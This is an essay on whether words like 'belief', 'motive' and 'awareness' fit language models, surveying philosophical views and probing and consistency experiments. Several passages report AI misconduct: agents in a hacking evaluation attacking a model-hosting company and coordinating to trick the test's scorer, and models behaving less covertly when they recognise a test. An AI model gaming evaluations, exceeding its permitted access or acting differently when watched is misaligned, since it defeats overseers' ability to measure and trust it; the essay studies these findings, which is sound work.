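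The engineer would do better with a reason that applies to the model but not to her. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues argued that text from a language model has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The engineer has shared thoughts with listeners all her life. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that models may have learned to represent their readers, especially after further training on people's preferences, and that nobody yet knows what sort of history a system needs in order to understand. Their reply is fair, but it shows only that the engineer has not proved her case.

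### G0034

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, warned his colleagues about mentalistic names in his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". Programmers were giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which made the programs look more impressive than they were. He suggested that a programmer rename the UNDERSTAND procedure G0034 and see whether he could still convince himself or anyone else that it did part of what we call understanding. We can still use mentalistic words under this test, but we need a reason beyond the fact that somebody has already chosen them.

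In Daniel Dennett's account, we adopt the intentional stance towards a thing to predict its behaviour. We treat it as a rational agent, work out what it would believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, quotes a passage in which Dennett says that his definition of an intentional system does not imply that such systems really have beliefs and desires, only that we can predict and explain their behaviour by ascribing them.

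We often talk about gadgets as if they had beliefs. Shanahan gives the example "My phone thinks we're in the car park", which he considers harmless because nobody goes on to treat the phone as a thinker, just as nobody asks a slow watch to get the time right in future. It is easier to go too far with a chatbot. He imagines Alice asking both Bob and a simple chatbot which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi, and Alice says that both of them knew. If Bob knew, she can also expect that he had her in mind when he answered, and that he could check a map if she doubted him. She can't expect the same of the chatbot, which answered as it did partly because a program had added hidden text before her question, presenting the exchange as a conversation with a knowledgeable assistant. Shanahan's advice amounts to asking, before we say "knows" or "believes", whether our listener will expect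 things of the machine that are true only of people.

In his 2024 reply to readers who had taken him for a reductionist, Shanahan explained that he had not used words such as "just" and "really" to make a metaphysical claim. When he writes that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means roughly that "belief" is not always the right word for a model, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. He also admits that the alternatives are clumsy. Instead of telling a colleague that a chatbot thinks she wrote a certain paper, one would have to say that its weights predispose it to emit one string when prompted with another. From that description, she couldn't predict what the chatbot will output when she asks for a list of her publications.

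People who say the same sentence about a machine may mean different things by it. In one of Datteri's examples, John shows an apple to a robot called NAO and says, "NAO believes that this is an apple."

- If John is an eliminativist about robots, he thinks that NAO has no beliefs, and he is not speaking literally.
- If he is a reductionist, he also thinks that NAO has no beliefs, but he means that something non-mental is true of it, such as that its object detector has output "apple" and not "banana".
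- If he is a fictionalist, he means only that NAO believes this in a story that he and a child are making up.

Datteri's reductionist is closer to Toon, whose make-believe describes real patterns of behaviour, than to a reductive materialist, who would say that some state of NAO's circuits is a belief. For an engineer, the important difference is between the reductionist and the fictionalist. If the detector had output "banana", the reductionist would retract his statement, but the fictionalist could leave the story as it was. We therefore learn nothing from the fictionalist's sentence about what the robot will do.

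Datteri also describes an instrumentalist, who uses the sentence to predict NAO's behaviour and has no opinion about whether its beliefs are real. This looks like Dennett's stance. But Datteri argues that attributing a belief to a robot is the same as believing that the robot has it. On this view, the instrumentalist attributes no belief to NAO and only accepts the sentence for a purpose, as we might accept a premise for the sake of argument.

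### One sentence about a motive

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, likewise describes agents coordinating to trick the scorer.

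Suppose our engineer wants to keep what METR found and drop the talk of motives. She could start with tokens and activations:

> For each agent, a program repeatedly ran the text so far through a network, whose activations determined a probability for every possible next token, and picked one of those tokens. Some of the picked tokens formed commands, including those that made up the attack. Other software carried out the commands, and the results became part of the text.

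If she had recorded every weight, input and random choice, she could make this as exact as she liked, and could in principle reproduce every token by rerunning the program. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, grants that explanations of this sort will often predict better than explanations in terms of beliefs and goals. But he thinks that they are hard for people to follow, don't show why the system acted as it did, and miss generalisations.

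All three weaknesses appear here. An attack meant to steal the answers would also have been a series of tokens and activations, so the engineer's version does not distinguish it from the attack METR described. METR's sentence suggests that the agents would have been less likely to attack if they had received a full description of the scorer at the start, and that many would have kept going if they had come across the answers but learned nothing about the scorer. To get these predictions from the engineer's version, someone would have to run the network on altered inputs, read its output, and decide which commands were attempts to find out about the scorer. METR also counted about 700 agents in the attack. They presumably all produced different tokens, and the engineer's version does not identify what they had in common.

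She could try dispositions instead:

> In circumstances like these, the agents tended to do things that yielded information about the scorer, and to stop once they had it. They were less likely to do things that yielded only the answers.

"Information" here can have the thin sense in which a tree's rings carry information about its age. This version gives both predictions and applies to all 700 agents at once, but it has trouble with failed searches. If an agent looks for a description of the scorer in an empty folder, it gets no information about the scorer, though the search is good evidence of what the agent was after. The engineer has to add that the search would have yielded information if the folder had contained what some state of the agent registered it as containing.

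The second version also leaves out how a motive combines with other states. If something in the agents had registered that a different company held the details of the scorer, they would probably have turned to that company. METR's sentence covers this case and countless others when combined with a claim about where the agents thought the details were, while a list of dispositions needs a separate entry for each case.

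The engineer can repair her version by mentioning states that register where things are and that guide what the agents do, but this brings her close to a standard definition of desire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Her repaired version has the same form, with "registers" in place of "believes". An eliminativist who tried to meet Baker's conditions ran into the same problem. Unlike the eliminativist, the engineer has a theory that does not depend on the repair, so she can stop at the second version if it is good enough for her purpose, such as deciding which tests to redesign.

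She might also have good reason to stop there, because METR's wording could mislead readers. A person who wants to understand something is usually curious about it, and usually still wants to understand it the next day. The finding doesn't imply that these agents were curious, or that the same model would pursue the same thing in another task. A reader may assume both from METR's wording, and the second version makes this less likely.

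### Counting awareness

Researchers sometimes keep an intentional term and decide what to count as an instance of it. "Evaluation awareness", for example, means a model's awareness that somebody is testing it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that it had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run, measured by how often the model's written reasoning referred to the situation as a test.

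If we call this quantity G0034, we can all agree that it rose tenfold. Calling it "awareness" implies that the model was picking up on something about its situation, which the count alone does not show. A model might write about tests more often without getting any better at recognising them, or recognise them and write nothing. Chalmers points out that models' written reasoning often misstates why they produced an answer. But OpenAI and Apollo reported causal evidence that the model was less likely to act covertly when its reasoning treated the situation as a test. This is a better reason for the name, because we expect someone who is aware of a test to behave differently.

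### One number for sixteen answers

If a model believes something, that belief ought to affect many of its outputs, including outputs that don't mention the belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with nine models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas. Every case depended on an unknown yes-or-no fact: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

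For each case, they asked for sixteen outputs with sixteen separate prompts: a numerical probability, two other ratings of how likely the thing was, and thirteen decisions. Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, one prompt told the model to act if the probability was above a third. Another offered a bet that won two points if the thing was so and lost one point if it wasn't. If p is the probability, the expected gain from this bet is

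2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is positive only if p is above a third. A third prompt made missing a real case twice as costly as a false alarm, which gives the same threshold. Someone with a single degree of belief, who cared only about the expected score, would decide all three in the same way.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen outputs for a case. For each decision j, they assumed that

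logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). The formula says that the higher z is, the more likely the model is to say yes. They inferred z from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others. If a model merely reacted to the wording of each prompt, this would not work.

The formula worked well for the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder measured how often its predictions put two outputs in the right order, and the best models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, compared with 0.5 by chance. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. They remained accurate for kinds of prompt, and whole areas, that had been left out when fitting the formula. For the best models, the probability given in answer to one direct question was over 90 per cent as useful for prediction as all the other outputs together. Weaker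 models were much less consistent, and often accepted a bet only at a higher z than they required for the same decision worded differently.

This is close to what McDermott asked for. We can call z G0034 and still find that it does some of what a belief would do. Interpretationists, who hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, would take this as strong evidence that the model has a belief. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that it has one. A simple calculator that estimated a patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would do perfectly on the kidney cases, and few people would say that it believed anything. But it could not handle the other two areas at all. An engineer who won't say "belief" can predict a capable model's decisions just as well by talking about z, but she would predict them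 less well if she refused to suppose that there was any such state.

It is less clear what the state belongs to. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Across 30 cases in each area, about half of the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. Two conversations with one model may therefore involve different beliefs. The same could be true of motives, in which case "the agents were motivated by" would describe several hundred separate runs that happened to agree.

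### Looking inside

Goldstein and Levinstein think that a system needs two things to have beliefs and desires: internal states that represent the world, and stable dispositions to act. They consider the case for internal representations quite strong. Their main example is a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a view of the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a second and much simpler program, to predict from the model's activations alone whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

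A probe might find information that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers changed the model's activations so that the probe would classify a square as white instead of black, and the model's moves changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the model was using a representation of the board. The model also played just as well in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training, so it had not simply memorised games.

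Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have stable dispositions, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a different agent with its own beliefs, which fits Smolin and Wilder's later result about separate pieces of reasoning. Or the model may have a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. The second reply is risky, since almost any inconsistency could be explained as a lie. In 2024 they judged the evidence inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder's results make the best models look more stable, though only for single decisions about yes-or-no facts.

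Some inconsistencies also matter less than they seem to. Language models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so never process the separate letters. People make comparable mistakes. Many of us answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although we know that it was Noah.

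Other researchers have looked inside models for a difference between what a model takes to be true and what it takes to be false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tests for this difference by implanting false facts in models, either through the prompt or by further training on documents that present them as true. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified the implanted falsehoods as true. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single model and trained probes to tell them apart. These probes identified most of the false facts, and they can't have done so just by detecting that a fact had been implanted, because the true ones had been implanted too.

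The falsehoods that escaped detection were the most plausible ones, so the probes may have been measuring how well a statement fits with everything else the model has learned rather than whether the model believes it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the same doubt about its own probes, which work well on new sets of statements but may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The paper also describes a probe trained to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods that they did not, which measured something almost unrelated to what the truth probe measured. A model that plays a character from the past may therefore have one internal mark for what the character would accept and another for what is true, and it is not obvious that either is a belief of the model's.

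A probe also gives evidence only about the moment at which we use it. Luo and colleagues studied models playing a guessing game about a secret concept, and treated a later readout as evidence of what the model had chosen earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that such a readout shows only what the model favours at the time of the readout. A child who is asked to think of an animal may not pick one until the questions have ruled out all but the giraffe. If she then says "giraffe", it doesn't follow that she was thinking of a giraffe all along, or that she changed her mind.

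### Attitudes without minds

Chalmers would like researchers to build what he calls a thought log, a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and other propositional attitudes. A very simple log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, with a confidence of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He calls the wider project propositional interpretability. It requires finding the proposition a system represents as well as the concepts active in it, because the concepts *delete* and *files* would be active whether the system was representing "delete the files" or "don't delete the files". It also requires finding the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that represents that the files will be deleted may be predicting this or aiming at it.

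Present methods fall well short of such a log. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, much as someone with that belief would. But when the researchers gave it "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Probes have a different limitation, because whoever trains one must already know which statements are true and decide in advance what to look for.

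Chalmers offers generalised propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind, to people who object that machines have no minds and so no beliefs. A thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. This suits an engineer who only wants to avoid the word "belief", but not one who denies that machines have any content, because a thermostat that represents the temperature has a state that can be wrong.

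Grzankowski and colleagues go a little further with what they call modest inflationism. They treat people's readiness to say that models believe things as some evidence that models do, which other findings could outweigh. They limit this to mental states with undemanding definitions. Following Jerry Fodor, they suggest that a belief might be just an internal state that has a content and the right causes and effects. They are much more cautious about conscious experience. The evidence from what people say is weak, since people also credited understanding to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. The undemanding definition is more useful, because it gives us something specific to look for.

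An engineer could accept that models have states of this kind and still say that none of them is really a belief. Chalmers thinks such disputes are at least partly about words. But if the engineer denied that these states exist at all, the dispute would not be about words, and the Othello experiment and Smolin and Wilder's results count against that denial.

Those results concern belief-like states. Chalmers notes that probing does not obviously extend to goals, because nobody has an independent record of a model's goals. When METR wrote that the agents seemed "motivated", it had to rely on what they wrote and did, since this is the intentional term for which researchers have the least evidence from inside the models.
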